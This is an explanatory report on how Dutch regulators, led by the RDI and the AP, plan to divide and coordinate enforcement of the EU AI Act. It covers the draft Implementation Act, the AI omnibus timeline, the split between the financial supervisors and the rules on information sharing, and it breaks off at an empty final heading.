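# Coordination between the RDI and Dutch sectoral regulators on AI Act enforcement

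## Why does the Netherlands need several regulators for one AI law, and how far has it got?

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets rules for artificial intelligence according to the risk it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, but national authorities are responsible for most of its enforcement. The Netherlands plans to divide this work among ten existing authorities. Two of them, the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), would also coordinate it. The RDI inspects telecoms and digital infrastructure. The AP is the data protection authority and has coordinated Dutch oversight of algorithms since 2023.

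In early December 2026 this was still a plan. The bill that would give the authorities their powers appears not to have reached parliament, though a growing part of the AI Act already applies to companies and public bodies.

### What the AI Act asks of a member state

In a letter of 20 April 2026, W.J.M. Aerdts, the state secretary for economic affairs, explained the plan to parliament (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). The letter describes four categories of AI. The Act bans a short list of practices, including manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers and users must meet requirements for areas such as data management and risk control. The Act lists these systems in two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that already need an outside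 check under EU product law, such as certain machines and medical devices. Annex III covers about thirty uses in eight sensitive areas, such as assessing students, selecting job applicants and scoring people's credit.

Transparency duties form another category. People must be able to know that they are talking to a chatbot, that a system is reading their emotions, or that an image or recording comes from AI. The last category is general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which the European Commission supervises. For everything else, each member state must designate one or more market surveillance authorities, which investigate AI systems, order corrections and impose fines.

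One of these authorities must serve as the single point of contact, which the Commission and the public can approach with questions about supervision. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body, so each country needs notifying authorities to assess and recognise the certifiers. Each government must also publish a list of its fundamental rights authorities, the existing bodies that enforce EU rights law in fields such as discrimination. Article 77 of the Act lets these bodies request documentation on high-risk systems. The Dutch cabinet published its list in autumn 2024.

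Several provisions of the AI Act make it difficult for a country to give all market surveillance to one body. For AI in regulated products and for financial institutions, the default supervisor is the one that already oversees them. A government may depart from this if it gives reasons, but the Dutch cabinet saw no reason to. For AI in law enforcement, migration and democratic processes, the Act sets specific requirements for the supervisor's independence. Supervision of AI in the courts may not interfere with judges' independence, so the cabinet turned to two senior judicial office-holders.

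The cabinet also wanted organisations to deal with supervisors they already know. But most Annex III areas have no obvious sectoral regulator, and dividing them up would have forced several bodies to widen their mandates and each build their own AI expertise. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat explained that the cabinet chose the AP for most of these areas to limit further fragmentation. Having ten supervisors is thus a compromise between sectoral knowledge and central expertise.

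### An inspectorate and an independent authority

One of the two coordinators, the RDI, is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and acts on behalf of its minister. The other, the AP, is independent. It has its own legal basis in the Dutch law that implements the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and no minister directs its investigations.

This explains a mismatch between the two documents of 20 April. In the letter, the RDI is the single point of contact and the supervisor for part of the country's critical infrastructure. The draft Implementation Act, in Dutch the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, gives both roles to "Onze Minister" (Our Minister), which Article 1.1 defines as the Minister of Economic Affairs. Article 2.2 lists the minister among the market surveillance authorities, and Article 2.3 makes the minister the contact point. Article 2.2 likewise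 lists the Minister of Infrastructure instead of the transport inspectorate, ILT. The draft names the AP, the financial conduct authority AFM and the central bank DNB directly.

The wording does not mean the plan has changed. Under Article 3.1, each market surveillance authority appoints the people who carry out its supervision, and the minister would presumably appoint RDI staff. The legal difference still matters because a cabinet member would formally hold the RDI's powers. For police or border AI, that would be hard to reconcile with the Act's independence requirements, and the cabinet assigned those uses to the AP.

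The cabinet wants AI Act supervision within the AP to be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it in rank. One board member would be the point of contact for the AI Act, and decisions under the Act would need that member's consent.

### From first advice to draft law

The cabinet asked the RDI and the AP's directorate for the coordination of algorithms to work out, together with the other regulators, how Dutch supervision should look. They delivered interim advice on 7 November 2023 and 16 May 2024, and their final advice on 7 November 2024. The cabinet then took almost a year and a half to decide. It missed the European date of 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's chapter on governance, including the duty to designate authorities, began to apply. Aerdts told parliament that the cabinet had accepted this delay so that the supervision could be designed carefully.

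On 20 April 2026 the cabinet sent its letter and opened a six-week public consultation on the draft Implementation Act. It had adopted most of the regulators' advice, and Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the AP, said it had adopted almost all of it, according to Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*. The bill is mostly about supervision and enforcement. The AI Act already contains the substantive rules, and the legal news service Conventus Law noted that the government had not used the Act's limited room for additional national requirements.

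Alongside the consultation, the cabinet asked all the intended market surveillance authorities to test whether they could carry out and enforce the law. The AFM received its request on 28 April and answered on 11 June in its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). It found its part of the work feasible provided that certain conditions were met, including cooperation agreements with other regulators and more staff than it had budgeted for. On 7 May, the minister of justice also asked the Raad voor de rechtspraak (2026), the council that represents the courts, for advice.

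After these tests, the ministry has to revise the bill and take it to the council of ministers, which sends it for advice to the Council of State, the government's highest advisory body on legislation. Once the ministry has dealt with that advice and the bill has full funding, the government can submit it to the lower house. The senate must then approve it too.

The funding condition is the best evidence of the bill's current stage. On 17 November 2026, three members of the lower house proposed a motion noting that the government had not yet reserved money for AI Act supervision from 2028 (Tweede Kamer, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*, 2026). They asked the government to report what supervision requires before the spring budget memorandum of 2027. If their description is right, in mid-November the bill did not meet the cabinet's own funding condition for submission. No opinion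 from the Council of State appears to be public either. The bill is therefore probably still between consultation and parliament, although a motion about money is only indirect evidence of this.

### Which duties apply, and which the EU postponed

While the Dutch bill moved slowly, the EU changed the law it implements. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, now known as the AI omnibus, as part of a wider package to simplify digital rules. Parliament settled its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the final text on 8 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

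The resulting calendar is in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026. (It gives 29 May as the omnibus's date of adoption, which does not fit the dates in the regulation itself.)

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the duty on staff's AI literacy; the original prohibitions |
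| 2 August 2025 | Rules on certifying bodies, general-purpose models, national governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment for AI |
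| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The largest change is the delay for high-risk systems. The rules would otherwise have applied to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers gave two main reasons in the *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (Europees Parlement en Raad, 2026): technical standards, which show developers how to comply, were late, and so were national governance arrangements. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Netherlands is an example of the delay in governance, as it has no market surveillance authorities in place.

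Other amendments change what Dutch regulators would enforce. Employers and developers no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate, but they must take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Since 2 December 2026, the list of banned practices has also included AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and a provider also breaks it by marketing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material without reasonable safeguards.

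The omnibus treats machinery separately by amending the EU's Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act. The Commission must now add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial commentary, these acts should apply by 2 August 2028, and manufacturers can meanwhile rely on standards made under the AI Act.

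The effect on Dutch supervision is probably modest. The April letter assigned professional machines to the labour inspectorate (NLA) and consumer machines to the product safety authority (NVWA) because both already enforce machinery law. The draft Implementation Act predates the omnibus, but the cabinet has promised to work the amendments into the bill where necessary and possible.

### What Dutch authorities can do in the meantime

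The AI Act's duties bind organisations from the dates set by the EU even if the Dutch Implementation Act is late, as the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat stressed. The market surveillance authorities, however, receive their task and powers only when the Implementation Act takes effect. The AFM said it expects to supervise the prohibitions and the transparency duties in the financial sector, but can begin only after formal designation.

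The draft Implementation Act would give Dutch authorities powers that none of them can yet use to enforce the AI Act. Inspectors could use a false identity to obtain an AI system for examination. With a magistrate's authorisation, they could enter a home without the resident's consent, and an authority could order the removal of online content if nothing else would remove a serious risk. An authority could also impose corrective measures and fine offenders up to the maximums in the AI Act.

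Regulators keep their powers under other laws. The AP can act under the GDPR when an organisation processes personal data for or through an algorithm in a way that is unlawful, unfair or opaque. The consumer and competition authority, ACM, can intervene when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers, and the RDI can check algorithms that affect the stability and security of telecoms networks. The AFM already enforces rules that bar financial firms from giving misleading information or treating customers carelessly.

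These powers cover only part of the AI Act. For example, the provider of a chatbot that hides from its users that it is a machine may have been in breach of the Act since August 2026, but the AP could act only if it found a misuse of personal data, and the ACM only if it found deception of consumers.

Authorities can also prepare the organisations they expect to supervise. In May 2026 the AFM published five expectations on how financial firms should counter discrimination, which it described as anticipating its future work under the AI Act. The journalist Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt* that in August the AP told certain organisations to start preparing for a test they must carry out before using high-risk systems, which becomes compulsory in December 2027. Such advice may influence careful organisations, but the AP cannot yet penalise anyone under the AI Act for ignoring it.

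The Commission is further along. It began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, the day the new transparency duties took effect, according to *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026). But it supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise the use of AI by Dutch employers and municipalities.

The Dutch enforcement gap currently covers the prohibitions, AI literacy and the transparency duties. It would have widened in August 2026 to hiring, education, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses, but the omnibus postponed the rules for those uses to 2 December 2027. If the cabinet waits for the spring 2027 budget round before submitting the bill, the two chambers will have roughly half a year to pass it by that date.

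## Which regulator would supervise which AI systems?

The cabinet would use existing supervisors where they fit and give the remaining tasks to the AP.

The table below shows the resulting division. It combines Article 2.2 of the draft Implementation Act with the lists in the cabinet's letter of 20 April, which parliament published as the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). Where the two differ, the table follows the draft Act. The split between the financial supervisors follows the AFM's June 2026 description. The split of critical infrastructure comes from *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the final advice of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur.

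| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AP (data protection) | Biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services and benefits, emergency services, law enforcement, migration and democratic processes; credit scoring and insurance pricing outside the financial sector; prohibited practices, transparency duties and AI literacy outside the financial sector |
| AFM (financial conduct) | Credit scoring and insurance pricing by firms with an AFM licence; transparency duties at all financial firms; some prohibited practices at financial firms; AI literacy at firms with an AFM licence |
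| DNB (central bank) | Credit scoring and insurance pricing by firms with a DNB licence; some prohibited practices, together with the AFM; AI literacy |
| RDI (digital infrastructure) | Radio equipment; critical digital infrastructure and the supply of gas, heating and electricity |
| ILT (environment and transport) | Recreational craft and cableways; road traffic and water supply |
| NLA (labour) | Professional machines and protective equipment, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres |
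| NVWA (product safety) | Toys, gas appliances, consumer machines and protective equipment |
| IGJ (health care) | Medical devices, including those for laboratory diagnosis |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI that most courts use in the administration of justice |
| Chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division, Council of State | AI that the division uses in the administration of justice |

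The law firm Loyens & Loeff counts eight authorities, probably because it leaves out the two judicial office-holders. The regulators had advised that the AP supervise AI in the courts, but the cabinet chose these two supervisors from within the judiciary. Under Article 2.5, neither would have the draft Act's enforcement powers, so neither could impose a fine. Anyone who believes a court has broken the AI Act could ask the procurator general to bring the matter before the Supreme Court, which would rule in writing. Such a complaint could not be about the content of a judgment.

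### AI in regulated products

The draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* would place supervision of high-risk AI in the twelve product groups of the AI Act's Annex I under existing product laws. Article 1.2 excludes these systems from most of the draft's own rules on designating authorities and enforcement. Chapter 8 amends the Telecommunications Act for radio equipment, the Commodities Act (Warenwet) for all products supervised by the NVWA and NLA, and separate laws for medical devices, cableways and recreational craft. If an AI safety component in a lift did not meet the requirements, the authorities would act under the Commodities Act, with fines up to the AI Act's maximums.

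(The amendment on recreational craft seems to contain a drafting error. Its definition of high-risk AI cites point 8 of the annex, which covers cableways. Recreational craft are point 3.)

The cabinet wanted this arrangement to prevent several authorities from supervising the same product. It would do so for the high-risk requirements, but Article 1.2 does not cover the prohibitions or the transparency duties. For a talking toy with high-risk AI, the NVWA would check the high-risk requirements, and the AP would check whether children can tell that they are talking to a machine.

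A separate part of Annex I lists laws on vehicles, railways and aviation. The AI Act does not apply directly to AI in products covered by these laws. The Commission will take the Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules for them. The regulators expected the ILT to supervise nearly all of this group once such rules exist.

### AI at work

The labour inspectorate (NLA) would have a substantial role under Annex I but none as a market surveillance authority under Annex III. In a warehouse, for example, the NLA would supervise an AI safety component in a robotic arm, while the AP would supervise the software that selects job applicants, allocates tasks or rates workers' performance.

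The regulators proposed this split. In November 2023 they described two options for each area of Annex III. The government could choose the sectoral regulator closest to the area's subject, or one broad authority that would draw on the sectoral regulators' knowledge. They then held workshops to compare the goals, mandates and powers of the regulators involved in each area. By May 2024 they had concluded that most sectoral regulators should not become market surveillance authorities for Annex III.

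Their main argument was that sectoral regulators see how schools, employers or public bodies use AI, but supervision under the AI Act also covers the companies that develop, import and distribute a system. These companies may have no other connection with the sector. To supervise recruitment software, for example, the NLA would have to investigate its developer and, if necessary, have the product taken off the market.

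The regulators also pointed to the range of rights involved. Sectoral regulators protect particular rights within their own fields, whereas the AI Act covers equal treatment, privacy and legal protection, so each sectoral regulator would have needed expertise in all three.

These arguments are weaker for the NLA than for, say, the education inspectorate. The NLA already performs market surveillance for machines and lifts, so it knows how to deal with manufacturers and unsafe products, though software developers and fundamental rights would be largely new to it. The AP helped to write the advice that gave it the largest role, but self-interest does not fully explain that advice, since the council of Dutch inspectorates approved the proposal for Annex III on 1 May 2024.

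The NLA would keep its powers under labour law. If an employer uses AI in a way that breaks that law, the NLA could act against the employer while the AP investigates the system and its developer. The same applies to the inspectorates for education, health care, justice and security, and taxes and benefits. The cabinet accepted that the AP would need their knowledge of how organisations use AI, and expects the authorities to make cooperation agreements.

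The Netherlands had less choice of regulator for AI systems used in law enforcement, migration and democratic processes. The AI Act requires the regulator to be either the data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The AP already meets this requirement.

### What the draft Act leaves to a ministerial regulation

Article 2.2 names more than one authority for several sets of rules. It lists the AP, AFM and DNB for the prohibitions, AI literacy, credit scoring and insurance pricing. It lists the AP and AFM for transparency, and two ministers, acting through the RDI and ILT, for critical infrastructure.

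Article 2.2(2) leaves the exact division to a regulation by the Minister of Economic Affairs, in agreement with the other minister concerned. The regulation would assign supervision by category of infrastructure for critical infrastructure and by category of operator for the other rules. "Operator" is the AI Act's term for a company or body that develops, sells or uses AI.

A minister can change such a regulation without a vote in parliament, which makes it easier to correct a boundary that causes problems. But it also means that parliament could pass the bill without deciding who supervises which financial firm. In its *Consultatiereactie* of 28 May 2026, the Dutch banking association (NVB) supported the use of existing supervisors but asked for clearer roles for DNB and the AFM. It warned that banks may not know which supervisor is competent in a particular case until the details are settled.

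The references in Article 2.2 are broad enough to include later changes to the AI Act. For example, the article covers the whole chapter on prohibitions, so the ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent would come under it without an amendment. The authorities would have limited powers to enforce the AI literacy duty. They could issue an enforcement order, but the draft contains no fine for breaching that duty.

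### Credit scoring and the financial supervisors

Under the Dutch Twin Peaks model of financial supervision, DNB supervises whether financial institutions are sound, and the AFM supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. For the AI Act, the cabinet plans instead to divide supervision of high-risk systems between them mainly by licence.

For a model that scores people's creditworthiness, the supervisor would depend on who uses it:

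- For a bank with a DNB licence, the supervisor would be DNB.
- For a lender with an AFM licence, it would be the AFM.
- For a provider outside the financial sector, it would be the AP.

The requirements are the same in each case. The AFM has licensed about 85 providers of consumer credit and 60 mortgage lenders, and it expected to add providers of short-term credit in November 2026. A similar division would apply to AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, with the AFM supervising authorised agents, who act on behalf of insurers.

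If a bank buys its credit-scoring model from a software company, DNB would supervise the bank as the user, but the developer may have no financial licence and could therefore fall under the AP. Under the final advice, the AP might supervise credit scoring developed by companies outside the financial sector. The ministerial regulation would have to settle whether this includes models sold to banks.

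**Transparency and prohibited practices**

The letter and the draft Act also differ on who supervises transparency duties at financial institutions. The cabinet's letter names both DNB and the AFM, while Article 2.2 of the draft Act lists only the AFM and the AP. The AFM therefore expects to check chatbots and deepfakes at all financial firms, including about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds that DNB licenses.

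For prohibited practices, however, the draft gives the financial supervisors a broader role than the letter does. The letter assigns the AFM the bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities where financial institutions are concerned, and leaves all other prohibitions to the AP. Article 2.2 of the draft adds DNB and does not limit either financial supervisor to particular bans. The AFM understood the draft to mean that it would supervise the bans on manipulation and exploitation by itself, and share supervision of the bans on social scoring and on certain predictions of criminal behaviour with DNB.

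The draft text does not fit that reading well. Article 2.2(2) allows the minister to divide the prohibitions by category of operator but does not mention dividing them by type of practice. If the cabinet wants the AFM to handle some bans at a bank and share others with DNB, it may have to amend the article.

**The AFM's objection**

The AFM supported much of the bill, but in its letter of 11 June it objected to the division of powers with DNB. It argued that the AI Act protects individuals and their fundamental rights, including consumer protection, which matches its own task as conduct supervisor. In its view, the proposed split did not fully fit the Act's aims or the Twin Peaks model and would hinder effective supervision. It wanted both authorities to supervise the prohibitions and the high-risk rules, each from its own perspective.

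A bank would then answer to both supervisors for its credit-scoring model. DNB could examine whether the bank properly controls the model and its risks, and the AFM could examine whether the bank treats applicants fairly. Under the current plan, the AFM would have no AI Act powers over the model, even though it supervises how the bank treats borrowers.

The AFM also described a practical problem that would arise if it found a breach of the transparency duties at a bank and the root cause lay in an AI system that DNB supervises. The AFM would be responsible for the breach and DNB for the system. This would probably not happen with an ordinary customer-service chatbot, because such a chatbot is not high-risk and DNB would have no power over its design under these rules. It could happen with a chatbot that also assesses loan applicants.

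The objection is persuasive as far as customers are concerned, but under joint supervision two authorities could ask a bank for the same documents and reach different conclusions about the same model. The AFM warned that it and DNB must not disagree about which systems are high-risk. Its proposal would make agreement more important, since both would apply the rules to the same firms. Article 2.2 already names both authorities for credit scoring, so the minister could perhaps make the change by listing banks under each.

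Before the bill appeared, DNB and the AFM agreed that existing financial supervisors are the starting point for supervising AI in financial services. They explained in their joint 2024 report, *De impact van AI op de financiële sector en het toezicht*, that the AI Act takes this approach. The AFM's later dispute with the cabinet is about how to divide supervision between DNB and the AFM.

**The banks' questions**

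The NVB also asked why the AP would supervise the AI that banks use to hire and manage staff, citing Article 74(6) of the AI Act, which points to financial supervisors for systems that financial institutions use. But according to the final advice, that provision applies only when the system is directly connected with providing financial services. Recruitment is hard to fit within that condition. The banks' argument is therefore mainly about convenience, since they would prefer supervisors that know their sector.

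The NVB could not tell whether the AFM would supervise transparency in everything a financial institution does or only in its financial services. If a bank uses a chatbot to answer job applicants, the AFM would supervise it under the broader interpretation, and the AP probably would under the narrower one. The AFM has said it would check all licence holders, which suggests the broader interpretation, but the ministerial regulation would have to confirm this.

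The NVB had a similar concern about the AP, which would be a privacy regulator, a market surveillance authority, a coordinator and a fundamental rights authority. Banks would have little contact with the AP as a market surveillance authority, but it could become involved as a fundamental rights authority if discrimination was suspected. The NVB wanted to know in which capacity the AP would be acting in such a case.

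### Consumers and the ACM

The consumer and competition authority, ACM, is not one of the ten. It is also not on the Dutch list of fundamental rights authorities, so it could not use Article 77 to request documentation on high-risk systems. It would continue to act under consumer law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms and other intermediary services.

The regulators recommended that the AP supervise the bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring, because these bans concern privacy, data protection and surveillance, and because the AP would already supervise most of the other prohibitions. They recognised that the bans overlap with, or at least come close to, the laws that the ACM enforces, and urged the AP and ACM to work closely together and align their strategies.

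The cabinet treated the AFM differently from the ACM. It made the AFM responsible for enforcing the bans on manipulation and exploitation in finance because the AFM already enforces rules against such conduct by financial firms. The ACM does comparable work in the rest of the economy, but the AI Act favours existing supervisors for financial institutions and contains no similar preference for consumer authorities.

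In practice the ACM may still handle many cases of manipulation. The AI Act's ban applies only if a system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Consumer law does not require proof of significant harm, so if a web shop's chatbot invents a shortage to make customers buy quickly, the ACM could treat this as a misleading commercial practice. The AP would become involved if the effects were serious enough for the ban to apply, or if the shop misused personal data.

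Consumer law also applies to recommendation systems, fake reviews and dark patterns (designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make). The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) noted that these practices can overlap with the AI Act's transparency duties when an AI system deals directly with a consumer. For example, a chatbot could disclose that it is a machine, as the AI Act requires, and still mislead customers about a product. The disclosure would satisfy the AP, but the consumer regulator ACM could act against the misleading information.

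The AI Act places duties on the people and companies that make deepfakes and on the developers of the software they use. The AP would supervise both groups outside the financial sector. But if the same company developed the software and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office may supervise the developer instead.

The ACM's role concerns the platforms on which deepfakes spread. Under the DSA it can check, for example, whether a platform based in the Netherlands deals properly with reports of illegal content. The DSA's specific duties to limit risks such as disinformation apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and the Commission supervises these. Marking AI-generated content under the AI Act could help platforms recognise it, so the regulators wanted the AP and ACM to coordinate. The media authority, the Commissariaat voor de Media, may also have a role,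 since the Media Act requires video platforms to protect minors and prevent incitement to hatred.

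## How would the regulators coordinate and share information?

To apply the AI Act consistently, the ten authorities need to agree on what it means and share what they find. Dutch regulators already discuss AI in several forums, but none of these has powers under the AI Act. The draft Implementation Act would require regulators to make cooperation agreements and allow them to exchange information. It would also give the RDI and the AP a coordinating task, but not the power to overrule other regulators.

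### The existing forums

The RDI chairs the Werkgroep Toezicht op AI, a working group on AI supervision with more than 20 participating regulators. As chair, it wrote the advice to the cabinet with the AP.

Two other forums then approved the final advice from the AP and the RDI. The Inspection Council (Inspectieraad), which brings together the heads of the national inspectorates, such as the NLA and the ILT, approved it on 8 October 2024. The Algorithm and AI Chamber of the Cooperation Platform of Digital Supervisors (Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders) approved it on 17 October. The ACM, the AFM, the AP and the media authority started the platform in 2021.

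Forums like these can adopt a common position, but their members keep their own powers, so a forum cannot assign a case to one regulator or stop another from acting. The draft Act does not mention these forums, so their role in AI Act supervision would depend on what the regulators agree among themselves.

The regulators were not sure that the existing forums were suitable. After the final advice, they planned to practise on sample cases and then choose a structure that fits a law covering every sector, without adding another layer of meetings. In June 2026, the AFM wrote that the regulators still had to work out how they would cooperate.

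### What the RDI and the AP would coordinate

In their first advice, published in November 2023, the RDI and the AP proposed dividing the coordination of supervision according to the AI Act's annexes. The RDI would coordinate supervision of AI in products and build up technical expertise. The AP would coordinate supervision of the sensitive uses now listed in Annex III and build up expertise in fundamental rights. In both fields, the authority responsible for a system would take the lead when it used its powers, and coordination would not reduce its responsibility.

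Under the final advice, each product regulator would need enough knowledge to judge the effects of AI in its own field. The RDI would help if a regulator lacked specialist knowledge or if acquiring it would be inefficient. The RDI would also raise problems that concerned several product regulators or that nobody else took up. It would collect information and write the reports to the European Commission that the AI Act requires, together with the AP where necessary.

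The regulators' most far-reaching proposal was for systems that extend beyond one product regulator's field. The RDI would take up these cases in consultation with the other authorities, and the law would have to give it the power to do so. The regulators left for later whether the RDI would enforce the rules itself or share enforcement with others. They made a similar proposal for certifiers that want recognition under several product laws.

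The regulators gave the example of AI in a factory machine failing and making food unsafe. This case would concern both the NLA and the NVWA, which also supervises food safety. The regulators could not yet say which of the two would be responsible under the machinery rules.

They proposed no comparable power for the AP, which would need it less. The AP would supervise most of Annex III itself, so there would be few cases there in which it was unclear which of two market surveillance authorities was responsible. It would coordinate mostly with regulators that have no powers under the AI Act, such as the education inspectorate.

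General-purpose models do not fit the division by annex, because developers build them into both products and Annex III systems. Dutch authorities will often supervise the systems that contain these models, so the regulators wanted the RDI and the AP to coordinate expertise on the models by working together, dividing the subjects, or doing some of each. They also proposed a national secretariat, with a basis in law, where the RDI and the AP would prepare the Dutch contribution to the European AI Board. Member states use the Board to coordinate how they apply the Act.

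The draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* does not mention a secretariat, and it does not divide coordination by annex. Article 5.4 gives the minister, for whom the RDI acts, and the AP the same three tasks:

- coordinating supervision, enforcement and implementation of the AI Act in the Netherlands
- contributing to its consistent application in the EU
- helping the market surveillance authorities develop expertise and suitable infrastructure

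The two regulators would have to write a protocol on how they work together and publish it in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. The protocol could bring back the division proposed in 2023, but the Act would not require it.

### The proposed cooperation agreement

The regulators wanted the law to provide for one multilateral agreement on AI supervision, with bilateral agreements for pairs of regulators that need more detailed arrangements. The RDI and the AP would organise the process, but all the regulators would decide on the content together and could change it only by consensus.

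Under the multilateral agreement, regulators would tell each other about AI incidents, signs of risk and ongoing investigations. They would also agree on how to interpret the Act's terms, when to ask each other for advice, and what to do when several of them have powers over the same case. According to the final advice, this would spare companies duplicate requests for information and a build-up of separate measures. The agreement could also cover practical matters such as money, staff and the use of each other's research facilities.

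Incident reporting shows why rules for sharing information matter. Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, and the AFM expects to set up its own reporting point for the financial sector. If other authorities do the same, reports about similar faults could go to different regulators. In 2024 the regulators had not yet worked out how to handle incident reports.

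They paid particular attention to disagreements and gave a hypothetical example from education. In it, nearly every Dutch secondary school uses the same high-risk AI system to assess pupils, and the system turns out to breach the AI Act and may discriminate. The market surveillance authority, which would be the AP, could order the developer to recall and repair the system and could restrict its sale and use in the meantime. Schools would suddenly have to assess pupils without it. The education inspectorate would want teaching to continue, but it would have no vote on the AP's decision.

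An agreement could require the AP to announce its plans in good time and discuss them with the inspectorate. It could also include a procedure for settling disagreements. The regulators did not choose one, because differences in their legal positions, such as the AP's independence, limit how they can settle a dispute.

Letting the regulators decide what the agreement says respects their independence, and they know best where their work overlaps. But an agreement that needs everyone's consent is unlikely to give one regulator the final word over another. In the school case, it could require the AP to hear the inspectorate before ordering a recall, and perhaps to phase the recall so that schools can prepare.

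### Why the ACM and others need a separate legal basis

Dutch administrative law requires public bodies to keep confidential information secret unless a law obliges them to disclose it or their task makes disclosure necessary. The AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation already contain rules on cooperation among market surveillance authorities and with fundamental rights authorities. The ACM and the education inspectorate belong to neither group, and neither does the NLA when it enforces labour law rather than product rules.

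Suppose the AP investigates a web shop's chatbot for prohibited manipulation. It finds too little harm for the ban to apply, but the shop's internal documents suggest that the chatbot misleads consumers. The ACM could use those documents to enforce consumer law, but the AP could not easily argue that sharing them was necessary for its own task under the AI Act.

The regulators concluded that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation would probably give them only limited help with coordinating and sharing information. They asked for a broad legal basis that would let all the regulators involved share information and set joint priorities, with protection for personal data and business secrets. They also pointed out that financial supervision law restricts what the AFM and DNB can share.

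### What Chapter 5 of the draft Act would require

The draft Act has separate rules for different groups of authorities. "National competent authorities" in the table means the market surveillance authorities and the notifying authorities.

| Article | Cooperation protocol | What the authorities may share |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Compulsory for the national competent authorities | Information from their AI Act work, if another of them needs it for an AI Act task |
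| 5.2 | None required | Information exchanged with other regulators, or given to criminal investigators, if a ministerial regulation names both sides |
| 5.3 | Compulsory for fundamental rights authorities as far as necessary, both with each other and with the national competent authorities | Information, including personal data, among fundamental rights authorities |
| 5.4 | Compulsory for the minister and the AP | Expertise and infrastructure that the two make available to market surveillance authorities |

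**The ten authorities**

All ten market surveillance authorities would apparently have to join the protocol under Article 5.1. This seems to include the two judicial office-holders and the product regulators, because the draft's exceptions for them do not cover Chapter 5.

The protocol would only have to contain agreements on interpreting the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible. The regulators could choose to add rules on incidents, investigations, overlapping powers and disagreements.

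Sharing information would be voluntary. The authorities "may" give each other information under Article 5.1, so the AP could not use this article to demand a file from DNB. The regulators had called for a compulsory structure for cooperation and the exchange of information. The draft makes the agreement compulsory but lets each authority decide what to share, unless the protocol or another law requires more.

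**Regulators without AI Act powers**

Article 5.2 would solve the web shop problem if a ministerial regulation named both the AP and the ACM. The AP could then give the ACM documents the ACM needs for a legal task connected with the development, sale or use of AI. The ACM could send information back if the AP needed it to carry out the AI Act. The article also lets criminal investigators receive information, but it does not give them permission to send any back.

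This is narrower than the basis the regulators wanted. The minister would decide which regulators can take part, and the article does not require a protocol with them or give them a say in priorities. The Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat called agreements with sectoral regulators an obvious step, and the regulators can still make such agreements voluntarily. But the final advice had described agreements on handling disagreements as especially important for the education, labour and justice inspectorates. In the school case, the draft Act would not require the AP to have any agreement with the education inspectorate.

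**Fundamental rights authorities**

Article 5.3 would apply to bodies such as the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights). They would need protocols only where these were necessary for efficient and effective work. The NVB thought this form of cooperation had not been worked out in enough detail. It noted that the AP, as a fundamental rights authority, could request information about a bank through the AFM or DNB, or prompt them to investigate, and asked how this would work in practice.

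Article 5.3 is the only article on information sharing that mentions personal data. Investigations of hiring or credit-scoring systems will often involve such data, so mentioning it in Articles 5.1 and 5.2 too would remove doubt about whether authorities may exchange it.

### What the coordinators could not do

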